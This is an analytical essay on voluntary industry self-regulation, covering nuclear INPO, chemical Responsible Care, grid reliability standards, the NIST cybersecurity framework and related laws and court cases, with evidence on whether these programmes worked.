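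The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) backed this system. It is the federal agency that licenses reactors, can order them to close and keeps full-time inspectors at every plant. INPO met the agency four times a year and told it about serious problems at particular plants. From December 1984 INPO inspectors reported pervasive safety failings at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, where some employees were sleeping on the job. INPO sent more inspectors and more strongly worded letters, but was not satisfied with the company's response. The NRC then ordered the plant to shut down. An INPO panel condemned Philadelphia Electric's plan for restarting it, and in 1988 several of the company's top executives lost their jobs, after which other utilities had little doubt that INPO could hurt them.

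Automatic emergency shutdowns became much rarer in the three decades after INPO's founding, and plants ran more efficiently. It is hard to say how much of this was due to INPO, because every utility joined, leaving no comparison group, and federal regulators were also responding to Three Mile Island. The Union of Concerned Scientists has complained that INPO did not inspect some plants rigorously enough and that it depends on the industry for funding. INPO's confidential grades may encourage candour, but they also prevent outsiders from checking such complaints. In 2002, while both INPO and the NRC were overseeing the industry, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a large cavity in the steel lid of the reactor vessel.

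INPO was unusual enough that Ellis (2015), one of its former heads, asked in *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* why it worked and why nobody could replicate it. The chemical industry had tried something similar with many more companies.

### Responsible Care

In December 1984 gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Canadian chemical companies launched a programme called Responsible Care the following year. Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop report that industries in 45 countries had adopted versions of it by 2000. The main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association (now the American Chemistry Council), adopted it at the end of the 1980s. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent. In industry polls, only people living within a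 few miles of a plant distinguished between chemical companies. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) report in *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* that the association also expected stricter regulation.

The American programme had ten guiding principles and six codes covering pollution prevention, process safety, employee health, distribution, product stewardship, and emergency response and community relations. The codes listed more than 100 management practices. In 2000 King and Lenox pointed out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that the codes prescribed activities but not results. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction" of waste and releases without setting an amount, so a company could in principle comply by using less office paper.

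The association made participation a condition of membership. Its members produced about 90 percent of the industry's basic chemicals, so nearly all large producers took part. Most small producers stayed out. In King and Lenox's data, only 130 of roughly 1,500 firms with chemical plants belonged in 1990, though they owned about a third of the plants.

Companies assessed their own progress each year and sent the association a report signed by the chief executive. No outsider had to check it. The association's stated policy was to revoke the membership of persistent offenders, but it had never expelled anyone for falling short. One board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law partly explains the association's caution, because it limits how far competitors can go in punishing one another.

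The programme's defenders could still expect it to work, because executives from leading firms could shame laggards at meetings, the codes could change what managers regarded as normal, and companies could learn from one another how to cut waste. Sceptics expected heavily polluting firms to join to improve their reputations and then do little.

### Did members pollute less?

King and Lenox tested these expectations on 3,606 chemical plants between 1987 and 1996. They used the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register to which plants must report their emissions, so their evaluation of the voluntary programme relied on a mandatory disclosure law. They weighted each of 246 chemicals by the inverse of the spill size that requires an emergency report, so a pound of the most dangerous substances counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They compared each plant's weighted emissions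 with the level expected for its size and line of business.

Firms that polluted heavily for their sector were more likely to join. After joining, members improved more slowly than non-members, by 0.045 points a year on a scale where annual changes had a standard deviation of about 0.4. The difference is small and loses statistical significance when the analysis controls for each firm's fixed characteristics. However, that stricter test has little statistical power, because it estimates the effect of membership only from the few firms that joined or left during the period.

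The industry as a whole cut its weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, which the association could easily have claimed as a success. However, King and Lenox compared the years before and after the programme began and found that non-members' annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by only about 2. They suggest that Responsible Care may have drawn critics' attention to the firms outside it. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than others, which would have made them look dirtier than they were.

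A more basic difficulty is selection. If companies joined because they found it hard to cut pollution and wanted help, members would improve slowly even if the programme was useful. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to avoid this problem by predicting whether a plant's owner would join from the circumstances of the owner's other plants. Pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey, for example, might make Dow more likely to join Responsible Care but should not directly change what a Dow plant in Louisiana emits. If pollution at the Louisiana plant then differs from that of comparable plants outside the programme, membership is the likely cause. The method fails if a firm that learns to cut pollution at one plant can then do it more cheaply at the others.

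The study published in 2013 covers 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001. On average, membership in the programme raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent relative to equivalent plants owned by non-members. Emissions in the sample were falling by about 4 percent a year, so the increase equals roughly four years of lost progress. The size of the effect is less certain than that figure suggests. An earlier draft, with a slightly smaller sample, found no average effect in most of its tests and an increase of 7 to 9 percent in a few. Neither version found that the programme reduced pollution on average.

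The same two economists reached a very different result for accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented about 3 accidents per 100 plants each year, a 69 percent reduction. When they instead matched members' plants with similar ones outside the programme, they estimated a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, which would still avoid about $180 million in losses a year.

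One programme could plausibly do both. An explosion destroys the company's equipment, injures its workers and makes the news, whereas routine emissions mostly harm people living near the plant. Managers therefore had their own reasons to follow the safety codes, but fewer reasons to follow the pollution code when nobody was checking.

### What outside auditors changed

In 2002, an industry representative responded to the pollution findings by saying that the association had already replaced the old codes with a modern management system and introduced a mandatory security programme with third-party verification (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, Duke Chronicle, 2002). The association also announced that year that independent auditors would certify every member. Certification began in 2005, all members had to complete their first audits by the end of 2007, and they must renew their certificates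 every three years. The auditors visit headquarters and plants to check that the company has a working system for setting and pursuing its goals, but they do not require any particular level of emissions.

Third-party certification let researchers test whether a lack of outside checks had been the problem. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. They compared the change in members' emissions after certification with the change at other chemical plants and found no statistically discernible effect. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, made the same comparison for the number and severity of accidents at 1,136 facilities and also found no significant effect.

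These results do not rule out a small benefit, and certification may have come too late to show a large one. By 2002, laws and regulations covered 75 percent of the activities in the original Responsible Care codes, up from 13 percent in 1988. Members and non-members alike had to do most of these activities, which left less for auditors to improve. But management systems, which auditors also check under ISO/IEC 42001, may be the wrong thing to check.

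King now lists outside coercion and impartial checks among the features of effective programmes. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, a Tuck School of Business page about this work, King cites a federal report that credits King and Lenox's research with helping Responsible Care "achieve its promise". The programme did adopt impartial checks, but it is hard to find evidence in later studies of emissions and accidents that it achieved that promise.

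Nearly 1,200 facilities now undergo the audits. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2024) showed that members' hazardous air pollution was 2 percent higher than in 2017, with 14 percent more facilities reporting. The 2025 edition showed it 6 percent lower. Neither edition compares members with nonmembers.

INPO had inspectors who knew the plants, an insurer that acted on their grades and a regulator that could close a reactor. King and Lenox quote Rees's description of the regulator as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Responsible Care had nothing equivalent for a member that ignored the codes. It also had to oversee several times as many companies, which is another possible reason for its weaker results. We cannot separate the two explanations with only two cases.

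### The legislative threat model

The gorilla can also be a law that does not exist yet. Segerson and Miceli (1998), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, model a regulator who offers a polluting firm a voluntary deal, knowing that the legislature may impose a mandate if the firm refuses. In its simplest form, the firm accepts a voluntary measure if

*V* ≤ *p* × *M*

where *V* is what the measure would cost the firm, *p* is the chance of a mandate if it refuses, and *M* is what the mandate would cost it.

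Suppose a mandate would cost a firm $10 million, and the firm sees a 30% chance that it will be imposed. Refusing a voluntary measure then has an expected cost of $3 million, so the firm will accept any measure that costs up to that amount. If the chance falls to 10%, the limit falls to $1 million, and the firm will reject a $2 million measure that it would have accepted before. The regulator could still get the firm to agree by reducing its demands until they cost $1 million. Participation would then be as high as before, but the public would get less protection.

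A credible promise of "no regulation" can therefore weaken a voluntary measure by lowering *p*. Calling a programme voluntary need not have this effect, because firms may still expect a law if the programme fails. At *p* = 0, the firm will do only what costs it nothing, unless the government pays.

The effect of a promise not to regulate depends on who receives it. The simple formula assumes that accepting the deal removes the threat of a mandate. If some risk remains, the firm should accept when the cost of the voluntary measures, *V*, is no greater than the cost of the mandate, *M*, multiplied by the reduction in risk. If *M* is $10 million and accepting cuts the risk from 0.3 to 0.1, the firm will pay up to $2 million. If officials then promise every firm a risk of 0.1 whether or not it accepts, the firm has no reason to accept. If they instead promise to spare only participants, and cut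 their risk to zero, it will pay up to $3 million. A denial of regulation can therefore help when firms fear that signing up will lead to a mandate. David Sacks reportedly had this fear about the June 2026 order on AI.

The model assumes that the firm is indifferent to risk, but a cautious company might pay more than $3 million to avoid a gamble on $10 million. It also assumes that a mandate is bad for the firm, but the boiler makers did not see it that way. It omits other benefits of taking part, such as INPO members' cheaper insurance, which would raise the amount a firm will spend.

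Another assumption is that firms that accept the deal will carry it out. If nobody can check whether they have, the cheapest option is to sign and spend nothing, and a stronger threat will make more firms sign without making their plants cleaner. Responsible Care was close to this situation before 2005.

When there are many firms, each is also tempted to leave the work to the others. *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2000) extends the analysis to an industry that must meet a joint target or face an emissions tax, and finds that some firms still have an incentive to participate. A firm will tolerate free-riders if its leaving would make the industry miss the target and trigger the tax for every firm, including itself. An agreement can therefore survive free-riding, but the participants bear the free-riders' share of the cost.

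Voluntary agreements can save money by letting firms choose their own methods, but Hansen (1997), in *Environmental Regulation through Voluntary Agreements*, shows that they can also raise compliance costs and leave society worse off, even when both sides accept them.

### Self-regulation to head off a law

The firm in Segerson and Miceli's model takes the chance of a mandate as given, but real companies try to change it. In the model in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000), firms act without waiting for a regulator to offer a deal, and clean up just enough that the public does not think a law is worth fighting for.

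The idea comes from the economics of market entry, with consumers as possible entrants into politics. Organising a campaign takes time and money, so they will do it only if they expect to gain more than they spend. Suppose a law would be worth $5 million to them and a campaign would cost $2 million. If the firms do nothing, consumers will campaign. If the firms voluntarily provide a little over $3 million of that benefit, a law would add less than $2 million, so consumers will not campaign.

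Maxwell and colleagues used membership of conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation, since it indicates how easily the public could organise. They found that a greater threat led firms to release fewer toxic chemicals. Membership is an imperfect measure, because places with many conservationists may also have customers and employees who want cleaner factories.

Both models predict that firms will do less when the threat is weaker, but they differ on the purpose of a voluntary measure. Segerson and Miceli's regulator wants cheaper pollution control, while Maxwell and colleagues' firms want to prevent a law. Public-opinion experiments have since tested whether voluntary action does reduce support for a law. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* sets out conditions under which self-regulation that prevents a law leaves some people better off and nobody worse off, once the money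 both sides would have spent on politics is included. In the example, consumers get about $3 million of benefit without a campaign. A campaign would have brought them $5 million but cost them $2 million, leaving the same net benefit.

That calculation depends on the firms keeping up the effort after the campaign never happens. They have a reason to continue if the public can see when they slacken and can organise again for another $2 million. If emissions are hard to observe, or the campaigners have disbanded and would be expensive to reassemble, the firms can quietly do less.

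## Grid reliability, a failed cybersecurity bill and the NIST framework, 2003 to 2014

The companies that run the North American electric grid relied on voluntary rules for almost forty years, and the arrangement began as Maxwell and colleagues' model would predict. After a blackout in 1965 cut power to 30 million people, a bill in Congress proposed a national council to coordinate the power companies. The bill failed, but it prompted the industry to create its own council, the National Electric Reliability Council (NERC), in 1968, according to NERC's *Milestones*. NERC's members agreed on rules for planning and operating the grid, but nobody could punish a company for ignoring them.

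### Voluntary rules on a shared grid

Grid operators need common rules because a fault on one company's lines can black out its neighbours. Under the basic rule, each operator must run its part of the grid so that it would survive the sudden loss of any single line or generator. After such a loss, the operator has 30 minutes to prepare for the next one.

NERC made the wording of its rules stricter long before it could enforce them. In 1987 it renamed its operating guides "policies" and divided them into things companies "shall" do and things they "should" do. Its board said in 1992 that compliance ought to be mandatory. After two large blackouts in the western states in 1996, some utilities there agreed by contract to pay fines if they broke certain rules. In 1997 two expert panels, one of them NERC's own, concluded that an increasingly competitive electricity market needed enforceable rules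 and that only a federal law could provide them. Congress had not passed such a law by the summer of 2003.

On 14 August 2003 up to 50 million people in eight states and Ontario lost power. The blackout started in northern Ohio, where the utility FirstEnergy had let trees grow too close to its lines. Three of its high-voltage lines failed, and its operators did not understand how serious the situation was because their monitoring tools were not working properly. Just before the first line failed, the system could still have survived any one of more than 800 possible faults, including the loss of that line, so the operators had a chance to recover.

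The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* lists seven violations of NERC's rules, four by FirstEnergy and three by the regional organisations meant to monitor the wider grid. FirstEnergy did not return its system to a safe state after the first line failed, or warn its neighbours.

Some of NERC's rules were too vague to be much use. Its standards did not define what a company had to do about trees near its lines. In one case the investigators could not identify the exact violation because the policy didn't specify which procedures it required. NERC's audits were irregular, and a company that failed one had no duty to fix the problem. The task force attributed much of this to NERC's structure. Its members drafted the standards and voted on them, so weak standards reflected what the industry was willing to accept.

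The task force concluded that clear, mandatory standards "might have averted the start of this blackout". This is plausible but hard to test, because FirstEnergy had also failed to study the weaknesses of its system, and a company that faces fines can still misunderstand its equipment.

NERC first rewrote its vague rules as 90 measurable standards, which took effect in April 2005 while compliance was still voluntary. That August, President George W. Bush signed the Energy Policy Act, which provided for a single "electric reliability organization" to write and enforce standards, supervised by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). FERC gave NERC the job in 2006. In *Mandatory Reliability Standards for the Bulk-Power System* (2007), FERC approved 83 of 107 proposed standards, and these became enforceable on 18 June 2007. It said companies should keep following the others voluntarily,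 as good utility practice.

Companies now face penalties of up to $1 million per day for each violation, although FERC notes that a penalty must be reasonably related to the violation's seriousness and take account of efforts to fix it. FERC also approved risk ratings for more than 700 individual requirements, so that violating an important one could bring a larger penalty, according to the law firm Troutman. In October 2009 Florida Power & Light agreed to pay $25 million over a 2008 blackout in southern Florida. Large outages have continued, including one in Arizona and southern California in 2011, and it is difficult to say how many others the standards prevented.

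Much of the industry wanted this law. NERC's board had been asking for mandatory rules for over a decade, and its members overwhelmingly supported the rewritten standards. A utility that pays to trim its trees is still at risk from a neighbour that doesn't, so it benefits when the neighbour has to trim too. In 2012 a group of senators tried to set security requirements for a much wider range of companies, many of which did not see the same advantage.

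### The Cybersecurity Act of 2012

The first version of the U.S. Senate's *Cybersecurity Act of 2012* (2012) was plainly regulatory. It aimed to protect critical infrastructure, such as power plants, water supplies and banks, from cyberattacks. The Secretary of Homeland Security would designate systems whose failure could cause mass casualties, catastrophic economic damage or severe harm to national security. The department would then set performance requirements for each sector that owners would have to meet. Officials could not tell owners which commercial software to use, or add requirements where existing regulation was good enough, and an owner could challenge a designation in court.

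After business groups and many Republicans objected, the sponsors introduced a rewritten bill in July under the same title, *Cybersecurity Act of 2012* (2012). It replaced the requirements with voluntary practices, which the private sector would recommend and a council of federal agencies would adopt. Owners who followed them would receive incentives, including some protection from lawsuits. Senate Majority Leader Harry Reid told colleagues that two of the sponsors had thought dropping the mandates was wrong but had done it to win support, according to the Congressional Record (2012).

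The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, still opposed the bill. The sponsors replied in a letter, published as *Rockefeller, Cosponsors Correct Chamber of Commerce Confusion on Cybersecurity*, that they were "baffled". They pointed out that in March 2011 the Chamber and other industry groups had themselves recommended incentives for companies to adopt security practices voluntarily.

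On 26 July the Senate voted 84 to 11 to take up the bill. Five days later the Chamber wrote to every senator, urging them not to approve government mandates in language that would "mischaracterize these standards as 'voluntary'". It added that it might count votes on the bill in its annual scorecard of members of Congress. On 2 August the Senate voted 52 to 46 to end debate, short of the 60 votes needed. A second attempt in November also fell short, with 51 votes for and 47 against.

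### Why the new label did not win acceptance

The Chamber had some grounds for doubting the word "voluntary". The rewritten bill would still have required owners of the most critical systems to report significant cyber incidents. Agencies that already regulated critical infrastructure could have turned the voluntary practices into enforceable rules, which Republican opponents said removed any semblance of choice (Next TV's *Senate Votes to Consider Cybersecurity Act of 2012*). The Business Roundtable (2012), an association of chief executives, acknowledged that the bill created no new regulatory authority but warned that its standards could become mandatory. These groups gave more weight to that risk than to the sponsors' description of the measure.

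They had also just read a mandatory version by the same sponsors. A company that had seen the Department of Homeland Security lose its power to set requirements in July could reasonably wonder whether the department would later ask for that power back. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have chaired the new council.

A more precise label would probably not have satisfied the Chamber, which disliked the government's role in principle. The Global Energy Institute's *Chamber Defends Its Stance on Cyber Legislation* (2012) reports that the Chamber objected to a "government-managed process" and said that even voluntary guidelines would "impose new obligations on participating companies". It preferred two rival bills on sharing threat information, according to Congressional Digest. Because those bills were available and anything stronger needed 60 votes, businesses had little reason to fear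 that refusing a compromise would bring a mandate.

The vote also reflected disputes over procedure. Republicans complained that Democrats were rushing the bill through before the August recess, and Democrats complained about Republican amendments on unrelated subjects such as financial regulation.

After the bill was defeated, Senator Jay Rockefeller, one of its sponsors, wrote to the chief executives of the 500 largest American companies asking whether they agreed with the Chamber. About 300 companies replied. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Summary of the Feedback on Cybersecurity from "Fortune 500" Companies* (2013), Rockefeller's staff reported that very few opposed the bill outright and that many supported a voluntary programme, so long as it would not become mandatory. The companies had reasons to be polite to a powerful committee chairman, and the staff who summarised their replies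 worked for a sponsor of the bill. Still, the replies suggest that the Chamber was more hostile than many large companies, and that even sympathetic companies worried that a voluntary programme would later become mandatory.

In July 2013 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter supporting S. 1353, the "Cybersecurity Act of 2013"* (2013) praised the "very sensible and nonregulatory provisions" of a new bill sponsored by Rockefeller. Like the rewritten 2012 bill, which he also sponsored, it offered voluntary standards for the same kinds of companies. But the 2013 bill put NIST, a technical agency with no power to regulate companies, in charge of developing the standards with industry, while the 2012 bill had given the final say to a council under the Secretary of Homeland Security. The Chamber also liked that the new bill left the details of a framework NIST was already developing out of law.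 Several things changed at once, so this comparison can't show which mattered most, but it does show that the word "voluntary" was not enough to win the Chamber's support.

### An executive order and five workshops

NIST was developing that framework because President Obama, no longer waiting for Congress, had signed Executive Order 13636 on 12 February 2013. The order directed NIST to lead the creation of a voluntary cybersecurity framework based on industry standards and best practices. An executive order can instruct federal agencies but cannot by itself create new legal duties for private companies, so the framework had to be voluntary unless an existing law allowed a regulator to require it.

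The order did address that possibility by directing agencies that regulate critical infrastructure to report on whether they had the authority to set requirements based on the framework. In May 2014 the White House concluded that existing rules, together with voluntary partnerships, were sufficient. Companies taking part in 2013 did not know it would reach that conclusion.

NIST published a request for information two weeks after the order and held five workshops between April and November, according to NIST's *Framework Development Archive*. Hundreds of organisations contributed. NIST released version 1.0 on 12 February 2014, exactly a year after the order.

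In December 2014 Rockefeller's bill became law as the Cybersecurity Enhancement Act. It gave NIST a permanent role in supporting a "voluntary, consensus-based, industry-led set of standards" for reducing cyber risk. It also prohibited federal, state, tribal and local agencies from using information that companies gave NIST for this work to regulate any company. A bank could therefore describe its weaknesses at a workshop, and its regulator could not use that information against it. Agencies with the necessary powers could still base rules on the framework itself, and some later did.

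### What the framework contains, and why nobody can fail it

The core, one of the framework's three parts, lists what an organisation should be able to do under five "functions": identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. Version 1.0 divided these into more than 20 categories and almost 100 subcategories, each describing an outcome. One subcategory under "detect", for example, is that the organisation analyses suspicious events to understand the attackers' targets and methods. For each outcome, the framework lists sections of existing standards that explain how to achieve it.

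The second part is a four-tier scale that describes how an organisation manages cyber risk. At the lowest, "partial", the organisation reacts to problems informally as they come up. The others are "risk informed", "repeatable" and "adaptive".

The last part is the profile. An organisation writes one profile of the outcomes it achieves now and a target profile of those it wants to achieve, then plans how to get from the first to the second. A small water company that has good backups but no way of noticing an intruder might add basic monitoring to its target profile and leave out more advanced measures that it can't afford. A large bank could choose a much longer list, and both would be using the framework correctly.

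The NIST framework has no pass mark because each organisation chooses its own target. This makes sense for a document that had to suit both water companies and banks, and it avoids giving false security to a company that meets a national minimum but faces unusual threats. But readers can learn very little about a company's security from its claim to use the framework, because the company could write an honest profile, set an undemanding target and do nothing more.

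Security specialists disagreed about the NIST framework when it appeared. *NIST Cyber-Security Framework Means Little Without Adoption* (Lemos, 2014) quotes Jeff Greene of Symantec, who valued it as a shared vocabulary that helped technical staff talk to executives. Dave Frymier, the chief information security officer at Unisys, doubted that companies would adopt it widely without incentives or legislation. He argued that companies that spend more on security than their competitors are at a disadvantage in the market, while a legal minimum would impose roughly the same cost on all of them. Utilities had a similar reason for wanting mandatory grid standards.

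### How many organisations adopted it?

Download counts don't show how many organizations used the NIST framework. NIST (2019) counted more than half a million downloads in the first five years, and the total had reached about 1.6 million by October 2021. But a consultant, a student and a power company each count as one download, and none of them has to use the framework after downloading it.

Surveys are somewhat better evidence. The Department of Energy sent a poll to 145 cybersecurity experts at 77 energy companies, and 71 percent of those who answered said their company had implemented the framework, usually along with the department's own security model. In a survey of 100 small and medium-sized technology businesses, 63 said they used it. Hospitals that responded to another survey had adopted 70.7 percent of it on average. These figures cover only organisations that chose to reply.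 The first two show how many respondents used the framework at all, while the hospital figure shows how much of it they used.

Very few agencies have measured adoption of the NIST framework. In 2018, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that none of the agencies responsible for the country's 16 critical infrastructure sectors had done so (*Critical Infrastructure Protection*, 2018). By GAO's 2022 report, agencies had determined adoption in three sectors and taken initial steps in four, but had taken no steps in the other nine (*Critical Infrastructure Protection*, 2022).

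Even the three successes provide little evidence about voluntary adoption. One was the government's own facilities, where a presidential order made the framework compulsory in 2017. A review the next year still rated 71 of 96 federal agencies at risk or high risk, partly because they had not adopted parts of the framework. Another was the defence industry. The Pentagon found that about 95 percent of the relevant contracts contained a clause requiring a related NIST standard, but such a clause is binding, and its presence does not prove that the supplier complied.

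Water was the only voluntary case. The EPA offered technical assessments to 264 utilities and counted 146 as having adopted the framework. GAO also describes these 146 as the utilities that requested and received an assessment, so the figure may mostly reflect how many accepted help. These utilities' use of the recommended security controls rose by about 32 percent. This is the best evidence that the framework changed what organisations did, but the utilities were volunteers and there was no comparison group.

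Agencies have since filled only some of the gaps. In January 2025 the Department of Agriculture concluded that adoption in the food sector was unknown, partly because companies were unwilling to share the information. The Treasury told GAO that it had no authority to make financial firms report. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2024) found a similar lack of data on NIST's recommended defences against ransomware. In 2026 the energy and transport departments still had not determined how widely their sectors used those defences.

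The framework's voluntary status is one of the obstacles to measuring its effect. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because a separate law made chemical plants report their emissions. Critical infrastructure companies did not have to report which parts of the framework they had implemented, so the government knew that the framework was popular but not how much it had improved security.

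### Why business accepted it

Companies liked the framework more than the bill. By 2018, a Chamber official who had defended the group's opposition to the bill in 2012 was praising NIST for making the framework a "practical, living document".

The voluntary label probably helped, since even companies sympathetic to the 2012 bill did not want a mandate. But the Chamber rejected the rewritten bill even though it also promised voluntary practices, so the label may have been necessary but was not enough by itself.

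Industry's role in writing the framework is a better explanation, because companies that spend a year on a document tend to find it reasonable and to trust the people they wrote it with. But the 2012 bill would also have let the private sector recommend the practices. The more important difference may be that under the bill a council of agencies, some of them regulators, would have decided which practices to adopt, while NIST had no such power over the companies at its workshops.

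Fear of a new bill seems less important in explaining why business became more cooperative, since a mandatory programme looked less likely in 2013 than in early 2012. The Senate had by then failed twice to pass a voluntary one. But the executive order left open the possibility that existing regulators would issue new rules, and some companies may have taken part to show that these were unnecessary, though it is hard to tell how many.

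The framework's flexible content probably mattered most. In Segerson and Miceli's terms, a framework that lets each company choose its own target can cost almost nothing to accept, so companies will accept it even when the threat of a mandate is weak. NIST's handling of the first update supports this explanation. NIST removed language on measurement from an early draft for further discussion, according to the Washington Examiner's *A small agency's framework of cyber standards has big role*. Companies also worried that regulators might use the draft's language on "compliance". NIST clarified that this meant a company's compliance with its own plans, and its programme manager conceded that the word was "confusing".

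## How voluntary cybersecurity guidance gained force or was replaced, 2014 to 2026

The NIST framework is still officially voluntary for private companies, but by the end of 2018 federal and state governments had attached consequences to it. The president had made it compulsory for federal agencies, New York had written a binding rule for banks and insurers that followed its structure, and Ohio was offering legal protection to businesses that used it.

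### Agencies, banks and contractors

President Trump signed *Executive Order 13800* (White House, 2017) on 11 May 2017. It required each agency head to use NIST's cybersecurity framework "or any successor document" and to report within 90 days on how the agency was managing its risks (Federal Register, 2017). Because the order included successors, it already applied to version 2.0 when NIST published it in February 2024 with a sixth function called "govern".

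The White House said the order held the government to the standards it recommended to private industry. Tom Bossert, Trump's homeland security adviser, said agencies would now "practice what we preach", MeriTalk reported. Trump did not need legislation because he already had authority over the agencies.

Financial regulators also had power over the firms they wanted to reach. New York's Department of Financial Services, which licenses banks, insurers and other financial companies in the state, introduced a cybersecurity rule in March 2017. The rule does not name the framework, but it requires each company to have a programme built around slightly reworded versions of the framework's five original functions. Companies must certify compliance every year, and the department can fine them. PayPal, for example, agreed to pay $2 million in January 2025.

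In 2015, federal bank regulators issued an assessment tool that drew on the NIST framework and said banks could choose whether to use it. But the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, announced that its examiners would use the tool in inspections, so a bank that preferred another method could expect to spend time explaining it. The regulators retired the tool in August 2025 and pointed banks to version 2.0 of the NIST framework, among other resources.

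The binding document for defence contractors is a related NIST publication, SP 800-171, which lists specific security requirements for companies that handle sensitive government information. The Pentagon wrote it into contracts, required compliance by the end of 2017, and mostly let contractors assess themselves. In January 2021 MORSECORP, a Massachusetts contractor, reported a score of 104 out of a possible 110. An outside consultant told the company in July 2022 that its real score was minus 142. The company did not correct the score until June 2023, after receiving a subpoena. In March 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle claims under the False Claims Act, which penalises people who deceive the government to get paid.

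The Pentagon concluded that it could not rely on contractors to assess themselves. The binding clause had existed since 2017, but in November 2025 the Pentagon began adding a certification requirement to new contracts to check compliance. Its published schedule extended outside assessments to many more of these contracts a year later.

### Ohio's safe harbour

Ohio's Data Protection Act, which took effect in November 2018, aimed for a "higher level of cybersecurity through voluntary action", a phrase the law firm Vorys quotes from the act in *Client Alert*. The act does not require businesses to do anything, and the legislature stated in it that it was not creating a minimum standard. The Ohio State Bar Association presented the law as a way to improve security without imposing uniform mandates.

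*Chapter 1354* of the Ohio Revised Code gives a business an affirmative defence, meaning that the business can defeat a claim if it proves certain facts. It must prove that it created, maintained and complied with a written cybersecurity programme that "reasonably conforms" to a recognised framework and contains administrative, technical and physical safeguards. The programme's proper scale depends on factors such as the size of the business, its resources and the sensitivity of its data.

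A business can choose from a list of frameworks that, according to the law firm ZwillGen, includes the NIST Cybersecurity Framework, several more detailed NIST publications and the ISO 27000 family of international standards. It can also rely on the payment card standard, PCI DSS, but only together with another framework on the list. Companies already subject to certain federal security rules, such as those for health records, can use their compliance with those rules.

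*Ohio's Data Protection Act*, from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, explains that the protection covers only tort claims, such as negligence or invasion of privacy, that blame a data breach on inadequate security. Suppose thieves steal customer records from a furniture shop in Ohio, and the customers sue for negligence. The claim fails if the shop proves that it had a suitable security programme and followed it. The customers could still sue for breach of contract if the shop broke a contractual promise to encrypt the records. A state official could also still bring a case under a statute.

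Proving conformity may be hard. Vorys points out that many of the listed frameworks, including NIST's, have no standard certification process. The NIST framework had appealed to businesses because it let them choose their own targets, but that freedom makes it awkward as a legal test. Because neither NIST nor the legislature set a pass mark, an Ohio court would have to decide whether a company's target was reasonable, probably after hearing from experts on both sides.

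Other states copied the idea with different rewards. In 2021, Utah offered a similar defence, and Connecticut protected qualifying businesses from punitive damages only. In 2025, Texas gave the same protection as Connecticut to businesses with fewer than 250 employees. These laws make the framework more valuable to companies that fear lawsuits, but they give companies that think a breach or lawsuit unlikely little reason to change.

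### SolarWinds and the risk of claiming to follow a framework

A company can also create liability by telling the public that it follows a voluntary framework. SolarWinds, a Texas company that sells software for managing computer networks, told customers in a "Security Statement" on its website that it followed the NIST framework. The statement also covered its passwords, access controls and software development. In 2020 SolarWinds discovered that hackers, widely believed to work for Russian intelligence, had put malicious code into an update of its Orion product, potentially giving them access to the systems of thousands of customers.

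In October 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, sued SolarWinds and its chief information security officer, Timothy Brown, for misleading investors. It was the agency's first cybersecurity case against a security chief. The SEC's evidence included a 2019 internal assessment in which SolarWinds appeared to meet only 21 of 325 security controls. Those controls came from a different NIST publication, much more detailed than the framework. SolarWinds replied that using the framework means evaluating your own security against it and does not require scoring well.

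Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the SEC's case in July 2024. He regarded the company's press releases, blog posts and podcasts as "corporate puffery", too vague for an investor to rely on (Tannenbaum and Rudawski, 2025, *SolarWinds Dismissed*). He also rejected the SEC's argument that weak cybersecurity breached the rules on internal accounting controls, because those rules concern financial transactions. He let the claims about the Security Statement proceed because it was specific and the SEC had plausibly alleged that the company's practices differed from it.

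Lawyers disagree about whether the claim about NIST survived. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Court Dismisses Most of SEC's Claims Against SolarWinds* (2024), the judge allowed the claims about every challenged part of the statement to continue but analyzed only those about access controls and passwords. Tannenbaum and Rudawski say only the claims about those two subjects went forward. Either way, the judge did not decide whether SolarWinds had been wrong to say it followed the framework.

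The SEC's position then weakened in 2025, when it accepted in a joint statement of facts that SolarWinds had used the framework and had carried out other practices it described. The two sides announced a settlement in principle in July but did not complete it, and on 20 November the SEC dropped the case permanently. In *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025), the SEC says that it did so "in the exercise of its discretion". By then it had new leadership that wanted to concentrate on plainer kinds of fraud, so the decision reflects a change of policy as well as weak evidence.

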